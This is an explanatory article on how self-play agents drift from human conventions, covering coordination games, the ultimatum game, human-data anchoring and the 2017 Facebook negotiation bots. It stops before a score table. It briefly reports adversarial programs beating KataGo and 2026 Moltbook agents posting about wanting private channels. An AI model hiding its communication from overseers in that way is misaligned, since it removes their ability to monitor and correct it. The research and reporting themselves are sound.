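# Self-play drift away from human conventions in negotiation and coordination agents

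## Background: conventions, self-play and human partners

Self-play trains a computer program by having it practise with or against copies of itself. It has produced programs that play chess and Go better than any human. It has also produced bargaining bots whose messages departed from human language, and players of the cooperative card game Hanabi whose hints a human teammate could not understand. These agents still did well with one another, using words, signals and habits that they had settled on together and that no person shared. *Drift* is this movement away from human usage while the training score keeps rising.

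The successes of self-play made human examples look unnecessary. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo, whose training began with records of human games, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2026). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then presented AlphaZero, which was given only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It started from random moves and reached superhuman strength at all three games within 24 hours.

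Lewis, Yarats and colleagues report in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) that when researchers at Facebook let two negotiation bots keep learning from each other, the bots' messages diverged from human language. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), self-play agents that excel at Hanabi with their own copies team badly with people and with self-play agents of other designs.

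### How self-play training works

An *agent* is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *reward* is a number that the designers attach to outcomes, such as +1 for a won game. *Reinforcement learning* covers the methods that change a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the quantity to maximise as an expected sum:

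V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here π is the policy, s₀ is the starting situation, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s. People are part of this expression only if a designer includes them in the reward or the environment.

Self-play is an easy way to supply the second player in a two-player game. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. In AlphaZero, for example, a single network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses these numbers to look ahead and choose moves for both sides. When the game ends, it is scored under the rules as −1, 0 or +1. Training then shifts the network's estimate towards the real result and its move probabilities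 towards the moves the search preferred, and the adjusted network plays the next game.

In a cooperative task, both copies receive the same reward. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) defines the self-play objective as finding the pair of policies, π₁ and π₂, that maximizes J(π₁, π₂), their expected score when playing together. Throughout training, each policy plays only with the partner that is learning alongside it.

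Self-play need not lead agents away from human conventions. AlphaZero independently discovered each of the twelve openings that human chess players use most. Those openings are strong under the rules of chess, so a learner that searches hard enough for strong play will find them. Much of what people do together has no such advantage under the rules.

### Conventions

Driving on the right works as well as driving on the left, as long as all the drivers on one road choose the same side. The philosopher David Lewis (not the Mike Lewis of the Facebook work) analysed such cases in his 1969 book *Convention*, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. Greetings are another example. Some groups shake hands, some bow and some kiss on the cheek, and any of these works once a group has settled on it.

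Lewis began with coordination problems, situations in which people all benefit from matching their actions and can do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of A and B, who want to dine together and do not care which of two restaurants they go to. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
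|---|---|---|
| A goes to Luigi's | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two cells are equally good, and no amount of staring at the numbers will tell A which one to aim for. If the problem keeps coming back, a convention can solve it. On Lewis's definition, a regularity R in the behaviour of a population is a convention for a recurring situation when the following five things hold:

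1. Everyone conforms to R (everyone drives on the right).
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform to R.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions (everyone wants to avoid collisions).
4. Everyone prefers general conformity to R, provided that at least all but one conform.
5. There is some other regularity R′, incompatible with R, to which everyone would prefer general conformity if at least all but one conformed to that instead (driving on the left).

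These facts must also be common knowledge: everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

The fourth clause makes a convention stable, since a driver who switches sides alone gains nothing and risks a collision. Game theorists use the term *Nash equilibrium* for any state in which no player can do better by changing course alone, and Lewis's conventions are a special case. The fifth clause makes a convention arbitrary. It does not require R′ to be exactly as good as R, so a population can keep a clumsy convention for a long time even when a better one is available.

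Philosophers have attacked virtually every part of this definition, and one of their objections matters for machines. Lewis's clauses are about what people expect, prefer and know of each other. Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that an isolated society might believe its language to be the only possible one and still have a conventional language. For Burge, the arbitrariness lies in the situation and the participants need not be aware of it, which makes his view much easier to apply to a neural network. A convention is a regularity that partners follow because each expects the other to, where another regularity would have served as well. For a trained policy, it is enough that training made an action likely because the partner responded to it in a certain way, and that a different pairing of action and response would have earned about as much reward. This leaves open whether the policy literally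 expects anything. *ConventionPlay* (2026), a paper on training agents for unfamiliar partners, omits expectations and defines a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that is enough, once known, for them to coordinate.

Some conventions are probably more arbitrary than others, as the philosophers Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor have argued. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on hints. The rules and goal of the game give players a good reason to tell a teammate about a card she can play at once, so that convention is not very arbitrary. Some trained agents use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card is playable, as Carroll, Shah and colleagues mention in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), and this convention is almost entirely arbitrary.

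Human conventions also belong to particular groups, so an agent that has learned one group's habits may still be a poor partner for another. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, point out that a community of competitive Hanabi players publishes and teaches its own system of conventions, so records of its games show taught play and may be of little use for understanding how beginners play.

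### Three kinds of game

The harm from a private convention depends on how much the players need each other. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts games by how closely the players' interests align.

The standard game of pure conflict is the *two-player zero-sum game*, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The players have nothing to coordinate, so a strong move works even if it is strange. Commentators found some of AlphaGo's most surprising moves beautiful, and Plaat notes that human players now take inspiration from its games.

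In *fully cooperative* games, such as Hanabi and Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together, all players receive the same score. A strange move therefore lowers everyone's score if a partner misreads it.

*Mixed* games combine shared and conflicting interests. Two people bargaining over a pile of goods compete for shares, but both may leave with nothing if they cannot agree. In Diplomacy, a board game described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), seven players fight for control of a map. They negotiate in private, make promises that are not binding, and then all give their orders at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a much smaller example, a telephone call that drops out. Each party would rather the other rang back and paid, but both would rather pay than not talk, and if both dial at once they get a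 busy signal. A rule that the original caller rings back would settle who dials, though it favours one side. Conventions are therefore useful in mixed games too, but a partner may also have reason to mislead.

Dafoe and colleagues think pure conflict is rare in real life. They cite a catalogue of 144 distinct two-player games in which each player has two options, and the great majority of these games contain some common interest. Yet many of the most famous achievements of multi-agent research are in games of pure conflict, such as backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. Self-play therefore owes its reputation largely to the kind of game where drift does the least damage.

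### Cross-play and zero-shot coordination

An agent's score with its own copy cannot reveal a private convention, because the copy follows the same one. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that must swerve left or right to avoid colliding. In one training run, both copies learn to swerve left, and in another, both learn to swerve right. Copies from the same run don't crash, but robots from independent runs crash half the time when they meet.

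*Cross-play* means pairing agents from separate training runs. *ConventionPlay* arranges the scores in a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is J(πᵢ, πⱼ), the score of policy i with policy j. Self-play scores lie on the diagonal and cross-play scores lie off it. If a safe pass counts as 1 and a crash as 0, one left-swerving and one right-swerving policy give ones on the diagonal and zeros off it, the same pattern as in the restaurant table. The drop from self-play to cross-play scores shows how much the agents rely on private conventions. However, Fukushima and Puphal observe that a drop in score shows only that a convention existed, not what it was or where in the game the agents used it.

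*Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating with a partner never met in training, without a chance to agree on conventions first. Hu and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different firms that must deal with one another in novel traffic situations. In the strict sense, the designers may agree on a learning method, but each must then train an agent independently. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) adds that the method cannot assume access to data about the partners' behaviour. In a looser sense, the partner can be any stranger, including a human.

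Agreement between independently trained agents should be distinguished from agreement with people. Treutlein and colleagues treat independent training as a proxy for the independent decisions people make when they face a coordination problem. This proxy can mislead, because two agents trained independently with the same method might agree perfectly on something no person would think of doing.

### Copying people, and staying close to them

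The direct way to give a policy human conventions is *behavioural cloning*, which uses supervised learning to train the policy to predict what people did in recorded data. For example, a network trained on the logs of many human drivers can learn how likely a driver is to brake, swerve or carry on in a given situation. The clone also learns the drivers' mistakes, and it becomes unreliable in situations that the logs do not cover.

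A clone can also serve as a *human proxy*, a model that stands in for a person in training or testing. Carroll and colleagues used clones for both. Reinforcement learning with a fixed proxy as partner yields a *best response to a human model*, a policy that scores as high as possible with that proxy but need not act like a person itself.

Researchers can instead let an agent pursue reward and charge it for straying from human behaviour. For this they need a measure of how far apart two policies are, and the usual choice is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. In a single situation, for an agent's policy π and a human-imitating policy τ, it is

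KL(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) · log( π(a) / τ(a) ),

where the sum runs over the available actions a. Suppose that 90 per cent of recorded drivers on a narrow lane swerve right and 10 per cent swerve left. A policy with the same odds has a divergence of zero. With natural logarithms, a policy that always swerves right scores 0.11, one that tosses a fair coin scores 0.51, and one that always swerves left scores 2.30. The measure charges little for making the common human choice every time and a great deal for making a rare one. If τ gives an action no probability at all, any use of that action makes the divergence infinite. The fixed policy τ in such a scheme is the *anchor policy*.

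### Four ways of tying an agent to people

Whether an agent needs some tie to human data or human play to deal well with people, and if so, how much and what kind, depends on what counts as a tie. At least four things could count as one.

Recorded human games are the most obvious source of information about human conventions. Clones, proxies and anchor policies are all trained on them, as were the initial models for the Facebook bots.

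Training an agent with live human partners takes a lot of people's time, because a person has to take part in every practice conversation. Lewis and colleagues note that their bot's training partner could have been a human, but they used a fixed model that imitated humans, and the training took 4,086 simulated conversations.

General human text ties an agent to human conventions more loosely than game records do. A language model trained on internet text learns a good deal about how people ask, promise and refuse, even without any records of the game in question. Developers can also use both sources. CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy agent, started from such a model and was then trained on messages from recorded games.

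Human knowledge can also enter through the task or the method, without any data. Some Hanabi programs follow hand-written rules that their builders took from human play. Hu and colleagues give their learner a list of the game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave everything important unchanged. Treutlein and colleagues hope to find general principles behind a human-like way of learning, so that each problem would not need its own human model. Whether this last sort of help counts as human anchoring is debatable, since every designer who writes down a reward puts some human knowledge into the system.

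An agent can lack one of these ties to humans and still depend heavily on another, so the claim that it "uses no human data" does not show that it is free of human influence. An agent trained without human data may also be tested with human partners. The test adds human influence only if the designers use its results to choose or adjust the agent.

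## Why self-play settles on conventions people do not share

### The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games

In chess and Go, self-play has a theorem behind it. John von Neumann proved it in 1928 for finite two-player zero-sum games, in which each player has a limited number of options. Write x for the first player's strategy, which may involve chance, y for the second player's, and u(x, y) for the first player's expected payoff. The *minimax theorem* states that

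max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v

The left-hand side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee against an opponent who knows x and responds in the most harmful way. The middle expression is the lowest payoff the second player can hold the first player to. Both equal v, the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, v is zero, and a player guarantees it by choosing each move a third of the time.

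Suppose self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium (x\*, y\*) in a zero-sum game. Because y\* is a best reply to x\*, it leaves the first player with the lowest payoff that any reply to x\* can. So u(x\*, y) ≥ u(x\*, y\*) = v for every y, and no new opponent can do better against x\* than the training partner did. In a balanced game, where v is zero, the policy does not lose on average to anyone, and its designers do not need to know how people play. But this guarantees only a minimum payoff. Playing rock-paper-scissors at random, for example, wins nothing on average even against an opponent who always plays rock.

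Zero-sum games can also have many equilibria, but the choice between them does not change the players' expected payoffs. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, studies Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker with three cards. At equilibrium the first player may bluff with the lowest card at any rate from zero to one third, provided the rest of the strategy matches that rate, and every such equilibrium has the same value. Two training runs may therefore end with different bluffing rates and do equally well against an optimal opponent. Leal penalized learners for straying from a reference policy, and changing that reference moved them to a chosen equilibrium with an average error of 0.007 across five small games.

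The theorem shows that a safe strategy exists, but self-play still has to find it. If two rock-paper-scissors players keep switching to the best reply to each other's last move, they cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever, but their average play is a third of each, which is the equilibrium. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the general result for *no-regret* algorithms, whose average shortfall against the best single action in hindsight shrinks to zero. When both players use one, their average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, but their current strategies may cycle or become chaotic. Designers therefore have to use the average strategy or add a correction that stabilizes the latest one.

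Real programs fall short of this ideal. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports attacking programs that beat KataGo, a self-play Go program stronger than human professionals, although the attackers lose to most amateurs. KataGo's developers added positions based on the attack to its training games, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new attacker that won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 network. More and better training is still a sensible response, because the theorem guarantees that a policy without such weaknesses exists.

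### Where the guarantee stops

One step of the argument fails when the players share a reward. A partner's best reply is then the one that helps the first player most, so u(x\*, y) ≤ u(x\*, y\*) for every y. This makes the training score an upper bound on the score with a new partner, instead of a lower bound.

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, define a strategy's *vulnerability* as its score with its training partners minus its score with the worst new partners it might meet. An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game has a vulnerability of zero. In the restaurant game, an agent that has learned to go to Luigi's has a vulnerability of 1, the largest possible, because a new partner may have learned a different equilibrium, in which both go to Fabio's.

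A third player can remove the guarantee even when the players as a group have nothing to gain from cooperating. In one of MacQueen and Wright's examples, players 1 and 2 can each attack the other or attack player 0, who can defend or relax. While 1 and 2 attack each other, player 0 can safely relax, and no player gains by changing strategy alone. But if 1 and 2 both attack player 0 while player 0 is relaxing, player 0 loses heavily. Self-play programs have still beaten professionals at multiplayer poker. MacQueen and Wright's experiments with Leduc poker, another small version of the game, suggest that self-play there stays among strategies that make the game close to a set of separate two-player contests. In seven-player Diplomacy, however, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) found evidence in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* that self-play reaches equilibria incompatible with human-like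 play.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues reduce the problem to a game in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they receive a reward of 1.0 for any of the first nine levers or 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing.

At the start of self-play, the policy pulls each lever about a tenth of the time. Pulling any particular 1.0 lever then scores about 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 on average, and pulling the 0.9 lever scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so training shifts probability away from the 0.9 lever. The choice among the other nine depends on chance. If one copy happens to pull lever 4 slightly more often, its partner scores slightly more on average by pulling lever 4 too. The partner then pulls it more often, which raises the first copy's average score for lever 4. This continues until both copies pull lever 4 every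 time and score 1.0, the highest score in the game. Another run may settle on lever 7 in the same way.

Two agents from separate runs are each equally likely to have settled on any of nine levers. When paired, they match with probability 9 × (1/9 × 1/9) = 1/9, so their expected score is about 0.11.

| Choice | Score with own copy | Expected score with an independently trained partner |
|---|---|---|
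| One of the nine 1.0 levers, picked by self-play | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| The odd lever, if both agents use this rule | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Levers 4 and 7 give the same reward. Hu and colleagues prove that a learning rule must treat interchangeable options alike when they have no labels. Two designers who cannot compare their agents therefore do best with a rule that favours the one lever whose reward is different, as Hu and colleagues' Other-Play algorithm does. Ordinary self-play will not choose that lever, because its reward is 0.9 and the others give 1.0.

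People rarely face options without labels. Hu and colleagues recall the puzzle of two friends who lose each other in New York City and have to guess where to meet. People can solve such puzzles with *focal points*, options that stand out because of a shared background. Two people in front of a real row of levers might both pull the leftmost and score 1.0. An agent that pulled the odd lever would score zero with either of them, even though that lever was the best choice based on the payoffs alone.

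### The ultimatum game

Both players in the lever game want the same outcome. Players in a bargaining game also disagree about who gets what, which gives an agent another way to fail when it plays with people. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to split a sum, say $10. If the responder accepts, both take their shares, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who foresees this should offer as little as possible.

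Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, trained two reinforcement-learning agents together on the ultimatum game, with money as the reward. The proposer learned to make unfair offers, and the responder learned to accept anything. By contrast, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen found in a 2004 meta-analysis of 75 results from 37 papers that human proposers offered 40 per cent of the money on average and that responders rejected 16 per cent of offers. People typically reject offers below 20 per cent, according to *Know your neighbor*, a study of how social context affects fairness.

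A proposer that keeps $9 and offers $1 therefore does very well with its training partner and badly with people. Suppose people accept this offer one time in four. The agent then earns $2.25 on average, whereas an offer of $4 that nearly everyone accepts would earn it close to $6. In simulations by Coletta and colleagues, the proposer offered more when the responder rejected low offers. They trained the responder to imitate answers from the language model GPT-4, which they had told to impersonate a human. This responder rejected offers below 20 per cent, and the proposer moved to keeping $8 and giving $2. When the instructions described the human as caring a lot about fairness, the split moved to roughly half and half. GPT-4 may be more lenient than the people it stands in for, since human responders often refuse offers below $3.

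The lever agent fails because neither player knows which lever the other will choose. Both would gladly switch levers if they could communicate, so a shared set of signals would solve their problem. It would not help the stingy proposer, because the responder already understands the offer and deliberately refuses it as unfair. The proposer's training rewarded only money, but people also care about how they are treated, so even an agent that speaks flawless English could bargain in a way that people reject.

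The two failures overlap because norms of fairness are partly conventional. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* notes that the game has many Nash equilibria. In one, proposers offer half and responders refuse anything less, so neither side gains by changing alone. Self-interested learners sometimes reach this equilibrium. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained agents in both roles with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that stores an estimated value for each action. Fair splits became common when the agents gave weight to both past experience and future reward, and play eventually stabilised in either fair or "rational" strategies. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about experience and future reward. Self-play therefore does not always produce stingy agents,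 but a monetary reward does not steer them to the particular split that a group of people considers fair.

The loss from private bargaining habits can also be small. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a study in which 129 people played 547 bargaining games with trained agents and reached a deal in 96.2 per cent of them. On one measure of bargaining success, an agent designed to be cooperative scored 44.51 with other agents and 41.35 with people. The researchers suggest that the agent may have overfitted to conventions it had learned with other agents.

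### Would more compute help?

Bakhtin and colleagues on the CICERO team write that in games involving cooperation, self-play without human data is not guaranteed to produce a policy that performs well with people, "even with infinite compute and model capacity". Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a complex game may allow arbitrarily many conventions for cooperating, and people may use only a few of them. Their clearest example is that an agent learning to talk from scratch with its own copy would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

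In the lever game, the self-play score stays at 1.0 and the expected score with an independently trained partner stays at 0.11, however long training continues. The agent that pulls lever 4 has made no error by the standard of its training, so extra compute has nothing to correct. KataGo's weaknesses, by contrast, are errors that better training could in principle remove.

The argument depends on three assumptions. First, several policies must score about equally well in training. If one policy is clearly best and people also use it, self-play can find it, much as AlphaZero found the popular chess openings. Second, the human choice must not follow from the rules of the game or anything else built into the method. Third, the partners must not adapt, because a person who notices that an agent always pulls lever 4 can pull it too in the next round.

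Even where all of this holds, it shows only that self-play may settle on the wrong convention, not that it always will or that every method without human data must fail. Agents that agree on the odd lever, for example, score 0.9 without any data about each other. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that methods without human data had shown some success in simplified settings, though as of 2022 none had proved competitive with humans in large collaborative environments. The case for human data is strongest in language, which involves so many arbitrary choices that no learner could work out English from payoffs. A learner needs some information about people there, but not necessarily a record of people playing the game in question.

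### Tipping self-play towards a group's convention

A small amount of information can be enough. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, consider an agent that must join a group with an established convention. The agent can practise in a simulator for as long as it likes, but it has only a few observations of the group, each consisting of a situation and the action that someone took in it. *Observationally augmented self-play* (OSP) trains every simulated player i to maximise

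J(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) + λ · Σ log πᵢ(a | s)

Here J is player i's expected reward with the other simulated players, whose policies are π₋ᵢ. The sum is over that player's observed situations s and actions a, and it rises as the policy gives those actions more probability. The weight on the data, λ, was 1 in the experiments.

The method uses the same feedback that makes self-play's choice of convention arbitrary. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) describes a convention's *basin of attraction* as the set of starting conditions from which self-play will arrive at that convention. In the lever game, a slight early excess on lever 4 decided the whole run. A few observations of people pulling lever 7 can deliberately create a similar excess on that lever, which self-play then amplifies until the agents settle on it.

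Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a version of this for a simplified learner. Two players start from random policies, overwrite them wherever they have an observation, and then take turns switching to the best reply. The theorem covers games in which this process always converges and in which, when one player moves closer to a convention, the other's best reply does too. In such games, observations never shrink the set of starting policies that lead to the group's convention, and at least one possible observation enlarges it.

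Forcing the policy to match the data throughout training would be riskier, because it can create new equilibria. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If one agent must always choose A, the other four can settle on B, a split that would not otherwise be stable. Gradually reducing λ to zero avoids this, although a fixed λ caused no visible problems in the experiments.

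The first experiment was a traffic game in which ten agents moved around a grid, gaining 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for hitting one another. Twenty runs of ordinary self-play produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. With OSP, a newcomer could learn which side the group drove on from 20 observations, two for each agent. Behavioural cloning on the same 20 observations did not produce a competent driver.

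In the language game, a speaker saw which of three landmarks was the goal and sent one of 20 symbols to a listener, who had to go there. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and agents from separate self-play runs communicated badly. Cloning was enough to train a speaker, which only has to match three goals to three symbols. It failed to train a listener, which also has to learn to navigate, even with hundreds of observations, while OSP succeeded with relatively few.

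The last experiment used a Stag Hunt, in which two agents could collect plants worth 1 point or catch a stag, worth 5 points to each of them, by stepping on it at the same moment. Both agents score more by hunting together, but an agent gains nothing by hunting while its partner collects plants, and ordinary self-play did not discover joint hunting in any run. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to change the payoffs to create partners that hunted. With a moderate amount of data from these hunters, OSP often learned to hunt in the original game, and it outscored pairs trained together by ordinary self-play.

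In these games, the agents gained most of their skill through practice and needed observations mainly to select a convention. The amount of data needed should therefore grow with the number of arbitrary choices. Which side of the road to drive on is one choice between two options, whereas a human language involves many thousands of choices.

The partners in these experiments were trained agents, not people, and the method assumes that the group it observes is already playing an equilibrium. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, warn that OSP may not capture partners of diverse skill when the data pool many players. The equilibrium assumption is a bigger problem in the ultimatum game. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* reports that experiments across societies do not find people following any of the game's Nash equilibria. A responder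 who refuses $2 gives up money, so if the reward counts only money, self-play will tend to train that refusal away again as λ fades. To bargain acceptably, an agent needs a reward or a model of its partner that accounts for such refusals.

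## The 2017 Facebook negotiation bots

Facebook's negotiation bots drifted from human conventions in two ways. When two bots learned from each other, their messages stopped being readable English. After the researchers corrected this, the bots bargained in fluent English but used tactics that worked on a simulated partner and drove people to walk away. These tactics hurt the bots' scores with people more than the garbled messages did, though the garbled messages made the news.

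### The game and the human dialogues

The two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls and exchange typed messages about how to divide them. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole pile is always worth 10 points to each. Lewis and colleagues generated the values so that every item was worth something to at least one player and some items were worth something to both, so the players cannot both score 10. After ten turns they may give up, in which case both score zero. When one player declares a deal, each separately records who gets what, and both score zero if their records differ.

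In one game, the pile held one book, one hat and three balls. A person valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2, while the bot valued them at 6, 4 and 0. The person took the balls for 6 points and the bot took the rest for 10. Economists call such a division *Pareto optimal*, because no other division would give one player more without giving the other less. To find one, the players have to learn something about each other's values, but each has a reason to hide or misstate their own.

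US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, supplied the human examples. They earned 15 cents per dialogue, plus 5 cents for the highest possible score. Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues covering 2,236 combinations of items and values, and set aside 252 of these combinations for testing. Dialogues averaged 6.6 turns and 7.6 words per turn, and 80.1 per cent ended in a deal. Other researchers still use the game; *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), for example, applies self-play to language models on a modified version.

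### How the bots learned to bargain

In the first stage, behavioural cloning, a small recurrent neural network learned to predict the next word in the human dialogues. This kind of network reads text one word at a time while updating a running summary. It processed each dialogue from both players' sides and learned to predict both players' words. A separate part of the network predicted the final division from the whole conversation. The resulting bot wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. Mike Lewis's slides about the project, *Deal of No Deal?*, illustrate this with a bot that answers "Sounds good to me!" to a partner who demands everything.

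In the second stage, a copy of this network practised with a partner and adjusted its choice of words to earn more points. The training algorithm, REINFORCE, gives each word that the bot produced a credit after the dialogue ends:

R(xₜ) = γ^(T−t) · (r − μ)

Here r is the bot's score, μ is the running average of its earlier scores, t is the word's position, T is the length of the dialogue, and γ is 0.95. Training makes words with positive credit more likely in similar circumstances and those with negative credit less likely. If the bot scores 9 when its average is 6, the last word receives a credit of 3, and a word 20 places earlier receives about 1.1. The formula has no term for English usage and cannot identify which words earned the points, so even a word that didn't help gains credit in a successful dialogue.

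The researchers also added a planning method called *dialogue rollouts*. Before each turn, the bot drafts 10 candidate messages. For each one, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, estimates the average score, and sends the candidate with the highest estimate. In an example from Lewis's slides, a partner offers the bot one book and wants to keep the rest. Accepting would earn the bot 2 points. If it demands all three hats, the partner agrees in one simulation, for 9 points, and offers two hats in another, for 6. The bot makes the demand because its average of 7.5 points is higher than 2. The bot's own network generates both sides of these simulations, so the plan can fail if real people reply differently.

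### When the messages stopped being English

Lewis and colleagues mention the drift in language only briefly, as their reason for not letting both bots learn at once. Both bots had first learned to imitate English, but when they practiced together, their reward depended only on the deal. If an odd use of a word happened to draw a profitable response, it could therefore become more frequent, through the same feedback that leads two copies to settle on lever 4 in the lever game.

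The bots in the published results trained under two restrictions. Their partner was a frozen copy of the imitation network, which could not learn to respond to a new codeword, so the learning bot had little to gain from inventing one. After every four reinforcement updates, the researchers made one supervised update on the human dialogues from which the bots had first learned English. This countered the effect of the reward by pushing the bot's word choices back towards those of the Mechanical Turk workers.

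The journalist Adrienne LaFrance published the famous transcript, which does not appear in the paper, in *The Atlantic* on 20 June 2017. Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017) reproduces her article. Poetry Foundation's *'balls have zero to me to me...'* (2017) reprinted the transcript on 21 June. Lewis's slides show the same lines and confirm that self-play with REINFORCE produced them.

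The transcript has twelve messages, six each from bots labelled Bob and Alice. Alice's messages are nearly all alike, beginning "balls have zero to me" or "balls have a ball to me" and then repeating "to me" over and over. Bob's vary more, with "i" appearing between one and five times in each. One reads "i i can i i i everything else".

It is unclear whether the bots were communicating. Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, suggested that a bot might say "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, translates Bob's message as "I'll have three, and you have everything else". This fits the three i's after "can", but it is hard to extend to another of Bob's messages, "you i everything else". A spokesperson for the laboratory told LaFrance that conversations like this one sometimes still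 ended in deals. That is some evidence of a shared code, since a deal required both bots to record the same division. But two bots could also have learned to record the same division whatever the messages contained. Researchers could have tested this by changing the number of i's in a message and checking whether the recorded deal changed, but Lewis and colleagues report no such test.

In Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, the linguist Mark Liberman compares the messages to what Google Translate produced when people fed it nonsense, and calls the bots' system an "experimental accident". He accepts the word "language" only in the loose sense in which people speak of machine language. Mike Lewis was similarly cautious, telling the fact-checking site Snopes that the bots had a simple language "in some sense". The transcript is good evidence that the messages had drifted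 from English, but much weaker evidence that the bots had built an efficient replacement.

### How a stopped experiment became a "shutdown"

Facebook announced the project on 14 June 2017 in a blog post that described both the fixed partner and the extra training on human language. The post explained that without a fixed partner the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) traces what happened to that phrase. On 14 July the design website Co.Design quoted part of the transcript and asked whether people should stop AI from inventing languages they cannot understand. The article correctly said that the researchers had chosen to make the bots use English. On 29 July the website Inquisitr reused the transcript in a story that mentioned Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Over the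 next three days, news outlets worldwide reported that Facebook had shut the system down.

One headline collected by Gizmodo read "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". An Indian news agency said that this had happened just days after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg quarrelled in public about the dangers of AI. They quarrelled in late July, about six weeks after Facebook described the remedy in its blog post.

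The researchers did stop some experiments, which may have helped the story to spread. Lewis told Snopes that they ended the ones in which the bots misused English words, then used additional techniques to get the behaviour they wanted. They made the change because they wanted bots that could talk to people. The project continued, and Lewis said "There was no panic". In a Facebook post reported in Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), Batra called the coverage "clickbaity" and explained that agents often find "unintuitive ways to maximise reward".

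Some of the corrections also contained errors. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* wrongly reported that the researchers had found and fixed a software bug. The software had worked as written, but the reward left out something the researchers cared about. Gizmodo repeated Co.Design's mistake of calling the bots a "generative adversarial network", a different technique in which one network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real ones.

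The story resurfaced in early 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI programs, posted about wanting private channels. Batra told Kahn that it felt like watching the same movie again. But the Moltbook agents were language models that were no longer learning from reward, so they could not have drifted as the 2017 bots did. Kahn suggests that they were imitating science fiction and ordinary human requests to talk in private. Their training text probably also included news coverage of the Facebook bots.

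### The scores with people

Lewis and colleagues compared four bots. One only imitated people, and the others added reinforcement learning, rollouts or both. Each bot bargained with the imitation bot and with Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers told the workers that their partner was human. The score columns below show the tested bot's average first and its partner's second, counting failed negotiations as zero.

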